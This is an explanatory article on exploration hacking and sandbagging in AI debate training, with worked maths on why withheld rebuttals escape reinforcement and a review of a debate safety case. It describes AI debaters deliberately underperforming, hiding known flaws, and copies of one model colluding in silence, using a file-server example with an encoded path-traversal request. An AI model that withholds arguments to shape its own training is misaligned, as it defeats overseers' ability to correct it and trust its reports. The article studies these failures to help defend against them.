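# Exploration hacking and sandbagging by AI debaters during debate training

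## Debate training, exploration and sandbagging

Debate training is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI debaters argue about a question in front of a judge, which may be a person, another AI model or a fixed rule, and which usually knows less than the debaters. The judge's verdict sets the rewards in reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes the model more likely to produce those that scored well. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). A judge can reward only the arguments that a debater makes, so if a debater could expose a flaw but almost never does, training may never correct the omission.

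### One debate about one function

Suppose two debaters are asked whether a short function returns the median of any list of numbers. The function sorts the list, divides its length by two, rounds down, and returns the item at that position, counting from zero. The first debater, the proposer, answers yes and argues that sorting puts the values in order, so the middle item is the median. The second debater, the critic, looks for flaws and points out that for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the function returns 3, while the median is 2.5. Even a judge who can't read code can check this by running the function once on that list, so the critic wins.

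The proposer might have replied that the documentation promises every list has an odd length. The critic's objection would then be flawed, and the critic would have to dispute the documentation. Irving and colleagues built the game around this chain of replies. Each exchange narrows the dispute until it reaches a point the judge can settle, so the debate follows one line of argument through what may be an enormous tree of claims and counterclaims. They compare it to Go, where an amateur cannot assess a professional's opening move but can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players.

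In theory, debate greatly extends what a judge can decide. A judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks who looks at one answer, with no opponent to criticise it, can handle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues prove that the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE with the help of two debaters who have unlimited computing power and play optimally. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long the calculation takes, and most theorists believe it is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

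The rewards are zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) formalizes this. Let V be the judge, x the question, and a and b the two debaters' strategies, with V(x, a, b) = 1 when the judge accepts the first debater's case. The first debater's expected payoff is P[V(x, a, b) = 1] and the second's is 1 − P[V(x, a, b) = 1]. The payoffs add up to one, so the debaters cannot both benefit from letting an error pass. Under the kind of protocol the paper defines, the debater arguing for the correct answer has a strategy with the larger expected payoff, even with limited computing time, but training still has to find that strategy.

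Debate training usually uses self-play, in which one model, with one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), plays both debaters. Irving and colleagues saw self-play as a way to keep the debaters matched in strength, which matters because a much stronger proposer could tell lies that the critic cannot refute. It also gives each side a harder opponent whenever the other improves. The hope that this training leads to truthful answers rests on their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a proposer that vouches for the median function keeps losing to critics that test it on four numbers, and it learns to answer truthfully because truthful answers win. They say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

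"AI safety via debate" included a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to its false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. A search procedure, rather than trained debaters, chose each move after simulating 10,000 continuations. It started with no preference for any pixel, so it was unlikely to leave a strong move untried. A language model starts debate training already much more likely to say some things than others, so it may leave strong arguments untried.

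### Why an untried argument goes unrewarded

Reinforcement learning for language models is mostly "on-policy", meaning that the model trains on its own samples. As Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* describes it, developers sample many responses to a prompt, score each one, and then fine-tune the model on those responses, weighted by relative reward. Data from any other source, such as human experts or another model, are "off-policy".

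If a critic raises the four-number objection with probability one in a hundred, the objection will appear about ten times in a thousand debates over the median function. Each time it appears, it wins, which makes the critic more likely to raise it again, and soon the critic raises it routinely. If the probability is one in a million, there is about a 90% chance that the objection never appears in a hundred thousand debates. In that case, training goes as it would if the objection did not exist, and even a perfect judge would not help, because the judge never sees the objection.

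Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, scores each response relative to the others sampled for the same prompt. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploration Hacking* that if a model gives the same response every time, all the rewards in the group are equal, the relative scores are all zero, and the model learns nothing from the rewards. This would happen to a critic that always concedes. Developers ordinarily encourage variety by making the sampling more random or by adding a reward bonus for diverse outputs. These methods work best when the better response is similar to what the model already says, so they may help less when a critic that says "I agree with the answer" needs to say "the function fails on 1, 2, 3, 4" instead.

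Training on off-policy data would avoid this difficulty where such data exist. Redwood Research gives the example of a chess model fine-tuned on grandmasters' moves, which will play at least as well as the grandmasters, or as well as it can imitate them if that is worse, even if it was holding back before. But debate is meant to supervise answers that people could not have produced or checked unaided, and nobody has expert rebuttals to those answers for a model to copy. Redwood Research therefore lists debate among the safety methods that rely on on-policy data.

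### Sandbagging and exploration hacking

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. A model sandbags if it can solve a test problem but gives a wrong answer on purpose, perhaps because a high score would lead its developers to restrict it. Exploration hacking means strategically avoiding certain actions during reinforcement learning to influence what the training reinforces.

Redwood Research illustrates exploration hacking with a model that learned of an undisclosed security hole in Linux while training on its source code. Its developers now train it by rewarding it for breaking into a Linux machine. As long as the model reliably never mentions the hole, the training has no successful use of it to reinforce. Hiding the hole is easy because the model already knows which action would earn the reward, and that action is so unlike its other outputs that random sampling will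 not produce it. A precise rebuttal in a debate can have both features, but a vague one probably lacks the second, since a few words of doubt might earn a little reward and lead to the full objection.

Exploration hacking and sandbagging overlap, but each can occur without the other. Jang and colleagues remark that exploration hacking can be thought of as sandbagging the training process itself. A model that deliberately fails a one-off test outside training is sandbagging but not exploration hacking. Jang and colleagues' formal definition of exploration hacking also covers a model that collects high rewards throughout training while steering towards whichever rewarded behaviour suits its own aims. The debater of most concern here does both by arguing worse than it can, which keeps its better arguments from being reinforced.

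Redwood Research also distinguishes hiding an ability from deliberately failing to develop one. A critic hides an ability if it could state the four-number objection but leaves it out. It fails to develop one if it avoids the experience it would have learned from. For example, a model that does not know which of ten approaches is best can pick one arbitrarily and stick to it, so training never reveals which is best. Similarly, a critic might read every program line by line and never try it on awkward inputs. The difference matters for risk because the model can still use a hidden ability for its own purposes, while neither the model nor anyone else can use one that never developed. In a debate, both leave the judge without the rebuttal.

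### Four reasons for a missing rebuttal

When a critic approves the flawed median function, the transcript looks much the same whatever the cause. The simplest cause is that the critic cannot find the flaw. In that case, it still reports that the function is correct when asked directly, however the question is worded, and the remedy is a more capable critic.

Finding the flaw may also require more computation than either debater has. Researchers call such an argument obfuscated. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a proposer that breaks a claim into subclaims, answers each of them, and gets exactly one answer wrong, but neither debater can feasibly work out which. The paper's example is testing whether a number is prime. Suppose a proposer insists that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The proposer offers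 two subclaims, that the number has no factor below some threshold and that it has none above it. An honest critic can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, so at least one subclaim must be false. Reliably identifying which, for any threshold, would amount to factoring the number, and no one knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

Prover-estimator debate is a newer protocol designed to remove the incentive for such arguments. The critic assigns probabilities to the subclaims and does not have to identify the false one. Even if this works, a critic might not use the rebuttals it does have. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds on this protocol and still lists the absence of exploration hacking as a separate assumption.

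A critic can fail to point out a flaw without deliberately holding back. Often it is capable of the objection but has not yet happened to raise it in the sampled debates, and more training or more varied sampling may well bring it out. Irving and colleagues described a related problem in 2018. Once both debaters have become honest, the critic has no lies to practise on and may forget how to point them out, so a debater that returns to lying wins for a while. They write that training against a pool of opponents from earlier stages sometimes breaks this cycle, but is not guaranteed to.

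In the remaining case, the only one of the four that is sandbagging, the critic knows the flaw and withholds it. "Knows" can simply mean that the model would name the flaw if asked differently. It leaves the flaw out of the debate so that training will not reinforce the habit of naming such flaws. More training of the same kind is unlikely to fix this, because the additional samples come from the same model, with the same near-zero probability of producing the rebuttal.

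The critic that deliberately never tries awkward inputs is a borderline case. In any single debate, it really does not know about the list of four numbers, just like a critic that has been unlucky. But it deliberately limits what it tries throughout training, and a researcher who reads debates one at a time would have trouble seeing that pattern.

### From a thought experiment to built examples

In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues discussed at length how debate might fail. They listed forgetting and collusion, and thought collusion could happen if the rules ever rewarded both debaters for seeming honest. Their list does not include a debater passing up winning arguments to shape its own training. That idea came from work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Jang and colleagues credit the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger with warning in 2023 that reinforcement learning might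 fail to bring out an ability a model has, and so give its developers false reassurance.

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt extended this concern to debate in Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)*. He identified debaters and critique-writing models as an important case because they might put very low probability on useful critiques, giving the people who rely on them for oversight less help than they expect. Later that year, Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, included the problem in a structured argument for the safety of a debate-trained system. Debaters might fail to use good counterarguments that they do not want humans to know about, so the argument needs an "exploration guarantee", which is evidence that the model is not forgoing substantial reward from strategies it has not tried. Buhl and colleagues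 acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to provide this guarantee robustly.

Jang and colleagues, writing in 2026, state that no one had yet validated exploration hacking empirically, and they built examples of it. They fine-tuned language models to underperform on chosen tasks and found that some of them kept underperforming despite reinforcement learning meant to recover the lost performance. These models worked alone and did not debate. The team also found that current frontier models, the most capable ones available, can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they have enough information about their training. They say the present bottleneck is acting on that reasoning.

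In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied models that hold back in debate. They expected debate to be unusually vulnerable to this because its judges are weak, its rewards arrive only after long exchanges, and its two debaters can collude. They tested small models on multiple-choice questions, and the models held back because the researchers had trained or instructed them to. As of that work, it was still a hypothesis that a frontier model would deliberately hold back in real debate training.

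Debate training without such interference has looked fairly healthy so far. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that when a language model trained alone against an AI judge, its rewards rose while its accuracy fell, which suggests it was learning to please the judge. When the model trained with an opponent, accuracy stayed near its peak. The paper also tested saved copies of the debaters against copies from slightly earlier and later in training. Win rates were fairly steady after about 40% of the run, with no clear cycling, which is some evidence against the forgetting that Irving and colleagues worried about. It is much weaker evidence against withholding, because a rebuttal that no copy uses cannot affect the win rates.

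## How a withheld rebuttal can survive self-play training

In a made-up example, a proposer submits a short program that serves files from a public folder, and argues that it is secure. The program rejects any requested file name that contains "../", which means "go up one folder". It then decodes the name, because web addresses can contain encoded characters. It should decode the name before checking it. The request "%2e%2e%2fpasswords" contains no "../", so it passes the check, and decoding turns it into "../passwords", which points to a file outside the public folder.

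The critic has the same weights as the proposer and knows about the hole. If it pointed out the order of the steps and gave that one request as an example, the judge could run the program and see it fail. But the critic makes this rebuttal with a tiny probability p, and the proposer wins whenever the critic stays silent. Suppose also that the model wants such holes in deployed code so that it can use them later, a motive that Brown, Kirch and colleagues imagine in an essay accompanying their debate experiments. Most of the arithmetic below doesn't depend on this motive.

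### The chance that the rebuttal ever appears

If the critic has one opportunity in each of N independent debates, the rebuttal appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The self-play run of Brown and colleagues provides a realistic N: it had 256 training steps of 128 debates each, or 32,768 debates. About 14% of their questions were on the topic where the debaters had instructions to underperform, so the right-hand column below assumes that only 14% of debates concern code with a hole of this kind.

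| Probability p of the rebuttal | Chance it appears if every debate concerns such code | Chance if 14% of debates do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 4.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99% |

If p rises by a factor of a few hundred, the rebuttal goes from almost certain to stay hidden to almost certain to come up. A model that wants to keep quiet has to keep p well below one over the number of opportunities, so in a run ten times as long, p has to be ten times lower. The developers don't know p and see only that the rebuttal hasn't come up. With p at one in 10,000 and a share of 14%, that happens in most runs.

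### How slowly training raises a rare argument

Appearing once is only a start. Reduce the critic's choice to two actions, making the rebuttal (average reward R₁) and staying silent (average reward R₀). Let z be the log-odds of the rebuttal, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The critic's expected reward is J = pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀, and since dp/dz = p(1 − p),

dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀).

This is the two-action case of a formula in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020). For any number of actions, each action's gradient is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If a win earns a reward of +1 and a loss −1, the reward gap is 2. With that gap, the gradient is 0.5 when the critic makes the rebuttal half the time, but only 0.000002, or 250,000 times smaller, when the critic makes it one time in a million.

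With step size η, each update raises z by about 2ηp when p is small, and raises p by about 2ηp². If we treat the updates as continuous, 1/p falls at the constant rate 2η, so a rebuttal that starts at p₀ becomes common after about 1/(2ηp₀) updates. A rebuttal that starts out a hundred times rarer takes a hundred times longer. The first doubling of p takes half of the total time, so a developer would see almost no change for much of the run, even if training was going to succeed eventually.

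That calculation uses the average gradient. Real training uses samples, so p stays flat for a long time and then jumps. Suppose each winning use of the rebuttal raises its log-odds by one, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The critic then needs an average of 1/p debates on vulnerable code before the first use, 1/(2.7p) more before the second, and so on, or about 1.6/p in total. If p starts at one in a million, that is 1.6 million debates, roughly fifty times the length of the run. If p starts at one in 10,000, it is about 16,000, which fits inside the run if every debate concerns vulnerable code but not if only 14% do.

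A third option can make learning even slower. Mei and colleagues work through an example with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the actions started at probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy came close to the best action within about 100 updates. When the best action started at 1% and the second-best at 5%, it took more than 7,000, because the policy first came to favor the second-best action, and the best action's advantage over that was only 0.1. The example uses exact gradients, so sampling noise did not cause the delay. For the critic, the second-best action might be a stock complaint about missing comments or error messages that wins nearly as often as the real objection.

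Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove a related result for language models in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. If the rewards for a prompt barely vary across the model's outputs, the expected gradient for that prompt is close to zero, however far the average reward is from the best available. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient of a whole batch, do not fix this, because the prompt still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. They found many such prompts in three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined. Raising the learning rate or rewarding randomness did not help enough, but a little supervised training did. On some datasets, demonstrations for 1% of the prompts recovered 96% of the reward that demonstrations for all of them gave. The models were small and old (GPT-2 and T5-base), and supervised training needs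 somebody who can already write the good answer.

A rare argument can even become rarer while the critic improves. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, study GRPO and its variants. They derive the probability that a group of N responses contains both successes and failures, so that the model learns something, but no example of a particular rare success:

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N,

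where μ is the chance of any success and τ the chance of the rare one. Say the critic wins 30% of its debates about some program by one argument or another, and makes the decisive rebuttal one time in 10,000. The probability is 42% for groups of two, 94% for groups of eight, and down to 5% only for groups of about 30,000. Very small groups often give no update at all and very large ones catch the rare argument, so the ordinary sizes in between are the worst.

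Because probabilities add up to one, when such an update raises the probability of the arguments that won, it lowers the total probability of the others. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct action rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on fewer correct actions. They caution against reading the exact boundaries as predictions for language models. Still, a critic's win rate could rise while p falls, without anyone intending it.

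### Why the total reward cannot reveal the silence

In ordinary training, a developer might suspect underperformance if the reward levelled off lower than expected. Self-play removes this clue because the same model plays both roles. When the critic stays silent about the file server, the proposer gets +1 and the critic gets −1. When the critic makes the rebuttal, these rewards are reversed. If the critic makes the rebuttal with probability p, its average reward is 2p − 1 and the proposer's is 1 − 2p, so the model's total reward is zero whatever the value of p.

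The model still learns, because the algorithm reinforces each role's arguments according to that role's own reward. Brown and colleagues' algorithm also kept a separate running average of reward for each role. If the critic's average on such code is about −1, a win is two points above that average, and the proposer's loss is two points below the proposer's. A single debate would therefore push the same weights towards making the rebuttal as critic and away from defending insecure code as proposer.

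So only the split of wins between the roles changes, and it is hard to interpret. Suppose 14% of debates concern a program with a security hole, and each role wins half of the others. A critic that always stays silent about the holes wins 43% of its debates overall, and one that always exposes them wins 57%. But if exposure then teaches the proposer to submit secure programs, an honest critic has nothing to expose in those debates, loses them, and is back at 43%. A model that has learned to write secure code can therefore have the same win rates as one whose critic stays silent about insecure code. To tell them apart, someone has to know independently of the debate which programs have holes.

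### Five places where the correction can fail

Brown and colleagues divide the process by which reinforcement learning removes an unwanted behaviour into five stages. Training must include situations that bring the behaviour out (opportunity), the model must sometimes deviate from it (failed execution), the deviation must change the reward (reward change), the reward must change the model (policy update), and the change must carry over to other situations (generalisation). If any stage fails, the behaviour can persist. They stress that ordinary flaws in the training set-up can cause a stage to fail, even if the model doesn't know it is being trained.

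For the file server, opportunity means that some training debates concern programs with a security hole that the critic would want to protect. If all the debates are about arithmetic, the critic never has to choose whether to report a hole. Self-play adds a further difficulty because the model itself may be writing the programs. If the proposer writes secure code during training and saves the holes for deployment, the critic has no holes to hide in training, and no amount of training on those debates would stop it from hiding them later.

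Execution fails when the critic slips, either by giving the rebuttal (the event with probability p) or by covering for the program badly. Brown and colleagues give the example of a debater that vouches for a wrong answer by appealing to some mysterious protocol. The judge sees through this and penalises it. The penalty does put pressure on the behaviour, but they warn that penalising clumsy attempts can teach a model to be subtler. The critic might learn to explain more plausibly why the order of checking and decoding doesn't matter.

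Next, the judge has to recognise the rebuttal as a good one. If it does so with probability q, and silence always loses, the reward gap is 2q instead of 2, and the escape takes 1/q times as long. Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random mistakes to average out over training and worry about systematic ones. A judge that sometimes misreads the example request slows the correction, but if the judge never understands coded characters, q is zero and the correction doesn't happen. The gap also closes if the critic can win without the rebuttal, for example with a spurious complaint that impresses the judge. Researchers can directly measure how much a weak judge slows recovery in practice by using critics trained to defer.

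The reward also has to change the model. A debate produces one verdict, and the algorithm spreads the credit over everything the critic wrote, which may include only two lines of rebuttal. Under GRPO, a group of debates that all end the same way produces no update. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) describes the same effect for problems that are too hard for a model.

To keep training stable, developers also often penalise the model for moving far from its starting point (a KL penalty). If the critic was already withholding the rebuttal at the start, the penalty protects that behaviour. Under the policy that best balances reward against a penalty of weight β, the odds of the rebuttal are e^(2/β) times their starting value. If those odds start at one in a million, the critic ends up making the rebuttal almost every time when β is 0.1, but only about 2% of the time when β is 0.2,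 however long training lasts. Clipping, which limits how much a single batch can change the model, also shrinks the effect of a rare success, though Brown and colleagues note that it can make it safe to take several updates from the same batch.

Finally, what the critic learns on one task has to generalise to others. A critic that has learned to expose the flaw in this file server may still hide one in a login page. Brown and colleagues expect a model with one overall strategy for underperforming to be easier to correct than one with different strategies and reasons for different tasks, because training against a single strategy on some tasks could weaken it on all of them. In their own self-play experiment, training appears to have failed at this last stage, through generalisation splitting.

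### When silence is easy to keep

Like the model in Redwood Research's example that knows of a hole in Linux, the file-server critic knows the winning move and is very unlikely to make it by accident. A secret password that two copies of a model use to recognise each other is a more extreme case, because random sampling will practically never produce it. Redwood Research is pessimistic about training models to reveal such signals.

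It is harder for a critic to withhold a rebuttal when a vaguer remark, such as a question about unusual characters, can lead training towards the full rebuttal. The critic then has to avoid those vaguer remarks too, and it loses some reward for each one it avoids.

The critic also has to know which holes to protect. A critic that approves every program follows a simple policy, but it loses every debate about an ordinary bug, which gives training many chances to correct it. A critic that exposes ordinary bugs and spares only the useful holes loses less often, but it must sort each case correctly. Training also keeps rewarding it for pointing out bugs, which is very close to the behavior it is suppressing. Brown and colleagues make a similar comparison with multiple-choice tests. A model can always answer "A" without thinking, but to choose a wrong answer deliberately, it must first work out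 the right one, which it may then accidentally reveal.

Knowing the rebuttal helps the critic avoid it, but may also make the critic more likely to leak it. Much probably depends on whether the model can recognise the hole without writing anything down. Redwood Research's examples assume that the model can reason reliably in its internal computation. If the critic has to work through the program line by line in text before it notices the hole, it will have written out the winning argument just before it needs to suppress it.

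A critic that doesn't know which move would win can still avoid learning it by choosing one of ten ways of reviewing code and using it on every program. Redwood Research calls this a "low entropy" strategy because the model varies its behaviour as little as possible. The strategy requires great consistency, because a critic that uses another method just once in a thousand debates will do so about 33 times in a run of 32,768, an average of between three and four times for each of the nine alternatives. Redwood Research is therefore less worried about this strategy than about models that hide what they already know.

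### Whether zero-sum rewards break the silence

A good objection to all of this is that debate rewards the critic for speaking. The true argument about the file server would earn it the most reward, and the proposer cannot reward it for keeping quiet. When both debaters give their own answers, as in Brown and colleagues' experiments, either can win by abandoning a shared falsehood. Brown and colleagues accept much of this. They write that zero-sum self-play very cleanly translates slips into changes in reward and puts strong pressure on each side to defect. They expect the outcome to depend greatly on whether there are any slips, at least when odd generalisation effects are not involved.

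The incentive is real, but it affects the model only through arguments the model actually makes. The 14% case has about 4,588 debates on vulnerable code and a judge that recognises the rebuttal half the time. If the critic slips and makes the rebuttal with probability p = 1 in 10,000 per debate, the expected number of rewarded slips over the whole run is 0.23, and the chance of even one is about 20%. At 1 in 100, there would be about 23, and the critic would probably not keep withholding the rebuttal. The objection therefore holds only if the critic slips often enough. A larger reward for winning would not change this much, because training cannot reinforce an argument that the model never makes.

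A few slips might be enough if rewarding each one made the model hold back a little less everywhere. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, describes a possible cascade in which each rewarded slip makes further slips more likely. His evidence comes from password-locked models, which researchers train to perform poorly unless the prompt contains a password. Reinforcement learning recovered their abilities fairly efficiently, but not extremely so, which he takes as some evidence against a rapid cascade. He adds that these models probably didn't understand that they were sandbagging, and that a model that did might recover its abilities faster or slower.

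The objection also assumes that the critic wants to win, which gives it a strong reason to defect. A critic that cares more about leaving the hole in place lacks that reason, and sharing weights with the proposer may make it even less likely to defect. Brown and colleagues think that copies of one model are likely to share goals and that each can predict how the other will reason, so they might settle on silence without exchanging a message. A model that identifies with both copies loses nothing overall when it loses as critic, because it wins the same amount as proposer. (In the file-server case the proposer barely needs to cooperate, since the critic can keep the secret alone.) Shared goals make slips rarer, but the algorithm can still reinforce a slip when one occurs.

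Shared goals of this sort require the copies to work out that they are the same model and to have goals that do not come from their prompts. Debaters are normally prompted to win their own side of the argument. If each copy simply adopts the goal in its prompt, the proposer and the critic have opposing goals and no shared one to protect. Brown and colleagues think models trained strongly to follow instructions are quite likely to take their goals from their prompts, and that exploration hacking is then much less of a problem.

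For the same reason, experiments with instructed models provide limited evidence about collusion. Brown and colleagues initially suspected that their debaters were colluding on the questions where they had instructions to underperform, but the debaters agreed with each other less often on those questions than on the rest. This is evidence against collusion in that experiment, but it is weak evidence about a model whose reasons for withholding a rebuttal come from its weights rather than its instructions. It is still a hypothesis that any frontier model has such reasons in debate training.

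## The debate safety case and its missing exploration guarantee

A developer who wants to rely on a debate-trained model has to show that the model is not withholding rebuttals. Buhl and colleagues worked out where that step belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their safety case is a sketch for a hypothetical system, and they mark where the evidence doesn't exist yet.

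In their setting, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model for its own AI research. One copy advises staff and cannot run code. Another, the agent, works in an offline datacentre on questions such as how best to cache context for a computer-using program. It runs for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. The main worry is that the agent might sabotage the research by faking data, running misleading experiments or leaving bugs in the code. Buhl and colleagues also name malicious code and escape from the datacentre as threats, but they work through only sabotage.

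### The four claims

The company trains the model by debate before deployment and keeps training it on debates about its actual work afterwards. The argument for safety then has four parts:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the model answers wrongly in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
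3. During deployment, continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Nobody can check the answers directly, so the argument for correctness is indirect. Buhl and colleagues imagine a procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each line of debate. They assume that this procedure would mostly find the truth, and they treat debate as a practical way to reach the same answers. Training only gets close to equilibrium, so debate reproduces the procedure with small deviations, and the safety case needs evidence that these deviations do not turn true answers into false ones. Buhl and colleagues are not sure how to show this and leave that evidence blank.

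Exploration hacking threatens the equilibrium claim, and through it the other three.

### From a flat reward curve to a global equilibrium

Developers can observe when rewards level off during training. If they have, and the outputs look at least roughly reasonable, Buhl and colleagues take that as evidence of a local equilibrium, where no small change of policy helps either debater. But the correctness claim requires a global equilibrium, where even a large change of policy wouldn't help either debater much.

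The file-server critic shows the difference. If it mentions the hole one time in a million, its reward curve looks flat, even though it would win every debate about that program, instead of losing, if it always mentioned the hole.

Buhl and colleagues bridge the gap by arguing that ordinary training could find the global equilibrium in a realistic time, that exploration hacking is the main thing likely to stop it, and that an exploration guarantee would rule exploration hacking out. Their evidence for the first step, which they call weak, is that computers can quickly solve games of this kind when the strategies fit in a table, but language models' strategies do not. They call the second step "mostly a hunch" and leave its evidence box blank. Training might instead get stuck at a poor solution by accident, and they have no good evidence against that. A model might also manipulate its own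 weight updates (gradient hacking), but they assume that a slightly superhuman model could not. They have only candidate methods for the third step, and they call this a "major gap".

Engineers in older safety-critical industries might find the debate safety case sketch odd. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper from the field of safety assurance, criticizes notation in alignment safety cases that omits the evidence-based justification it is supposed to set out. Buhl and colleagues at least mark the gaps in their argument, and they say plainly that nobody could make a strong argument from the sketch with current techniques.

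### How close to equilibrium training has to get

Buhl and colleagues planned to support the correctness claim with prover-estimator debate, whose proof was still unpublished. In this protocol, the proposer is called the prover and the critic is called the estimator. The estimator assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims. The prover then picks one subclaim to examine further and earns a reward for correctly saying whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. After several rounds, a human judges one small claim directly.

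An estimator can hold back by assigning a high probability to a subclaim it has reason to doubt. For the file server, it might put 97% on the claim that decoding never changes a file name that has passed the check. The prover could earn reward by calling that figure too high and taking the claim to the human, so the error goes uncaught only if both debaters pass up reward. Rivals should find that hard to sustain, but it should be easier for two copies of one model with a common aim.

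*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, revised in July 2026 to correct an error in its main theorem, proves that in every approximate equilibrium the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. The proof assumes that the model can answer the subclaims it raises and that its conclusions are stable. Stability has a parameter ρ: if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most 1%, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ%. The equilibrium may be approximate only in that neither debater forgoes more than α in average payoff, where

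α < ε / ρ^(d+1)

and d is the depth of the decomposition. One example in the paper, a claim that most studies support a drug when two thirds of them do, has ρ = 4. With d = 3 and ε = 0.02, which allows wrong answers up to 10% of the time, α must be below about 0.00008 on a scale from −1 to 1. If payoffs typically vary by 0.1 from one debate to the next, it takes about 1.6 million debates to measure an average that precisely. An exploration guarantee good enough for this theorem would have to exclude very small amounts of forgone reward.

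The paper suggests that developers can judge success by the prover's average payoff, because a prover with wrong answers earns less. This works only when the estimator plays close to its best. In the example above, an honest prover can get a payoff of 1/256. If the estimator vouches for a wrong answer at every stage, a prover with that answer can stop challenging the estimator's figures and get the same 1/256.

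There is little evidence on how the protocol behaves in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report what they call the first end-to-end test of it with reinforcement learning and language models, using long reading tasks with checkable answers. They subtitled the paper a study of "incentive misalignment", although they had taken care to align the rewards with the theory.

### What an untried rebuttal does to the error rate

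The sketch allows some wrong answers because the setting is meant to be low-stakes, so that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let m be the most that any one decision can cost, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T the total number of decisions. Compared with a fully aligned system, the loss grows no faster than

m·k·√T + m·ε′·T,

ignoring constants. The first term is the cost of adapting to new conditions, and the second comes from errors that debate never corrects. With k = 10 and ε′ = 1%, the two are equal at a million decisions, and after that the uncorrected errors dominate.

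Buhl and colleagues assess sabotage by counting bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 500 actions in a run, and ruining a paper without being caught takes 20 bad ones. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of reaching 20 is less than one in a million. But if the critic habitually approves one kind of flaw and the true rate is 5%, the chance rises to nearly nine in ten, while the developers still believe the rate is 1%.

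Continued training does not fix the argument, because the same critic judges the agent's work during deployment. The final check has the same weakness. The company releases a paper only if it survives several separate debates. Only one in 100,000 false papers would survive five debates if the critic caught the flaw nine times in ten, but all except about five in a million would survive if the critic mentioned it one time in a million.

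Even if the average error rate is correct, the errors may be concentrated in some runs. The Institute's alignment team points out in its research agenda that learning theory usually treats the remaining errors as random, but an advanced model might choose where they occur. For example, 100 runs of 500 actions each, with a 1% error rate, contain 500 bad actions, enough for 20 in each of 25 runs. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop runs from coordinating, but Buhl and colleagues concede that copies of the same model might do so without communicating.

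A critic can also withhold selectively. If it stays silent about one useful security hole that comes up in 0.1% of debates, it forgoes at most 0.002 in average reward per debate, on a scale from −1 to 1. That could still satisfy a guarantee against forgoing "substantial" reward. This may be tolerable in a low-stakes setting, because the resulting errors are equally rare. It isn't tolerable where one such hole could be catastrophic, and Buhl and colleagues say that their argument does not extend to those settings as it stands. In a discussion of the version that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) posted on a forum, one of them called the low-stakes claim the weakest part of the sketch. The claim could fail if, for instance, the agent talked staff out of the precautions or tampered with its own retraining.

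### Five ways to look for unexplored reward

Buhl and colleagues describe six possible sources of an exploration guarantee in one sentence each. They strongly expect developers will need new "white-box" techniques, which examine a model's internal workings as well as its outputs.

One idea is to train a separate model to predict returns to exploration. It might learn from past training runs in which extra exploration did or did not uncover more reward, and then estimate how much reward a new debater is missing. Estimates near zero would be reassuring if the predictor had been accurate on runs outside its training data. But its training examples can include only discoveries that somebody eventually made. If no debater in any past run ever revealed a hole it had been concealing, the predictor has no example of such concealment to learn from.

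Developers could also sample many arguments from a trusted model, one they have good reason to think is trying, and keep the best. This "best-of-n" sampling measures how much a model can gain from more attempts, which sets a minimum for what the debater should have found with more training. Suppose the trusted model finds the file-server rebuttal in 1% of its attempts. The chance of finding it at least once is 63% in a hundred attempts and 99% in five hundred, so a debater that never makes it looks suspicious. Matching the trusted model's best arguments provides some reassurance, but only about rebuttals the trusted model can find. Trusted models are likely to be weaker than the debater, and the rebuttals that matter most are those only the stronger model can find.

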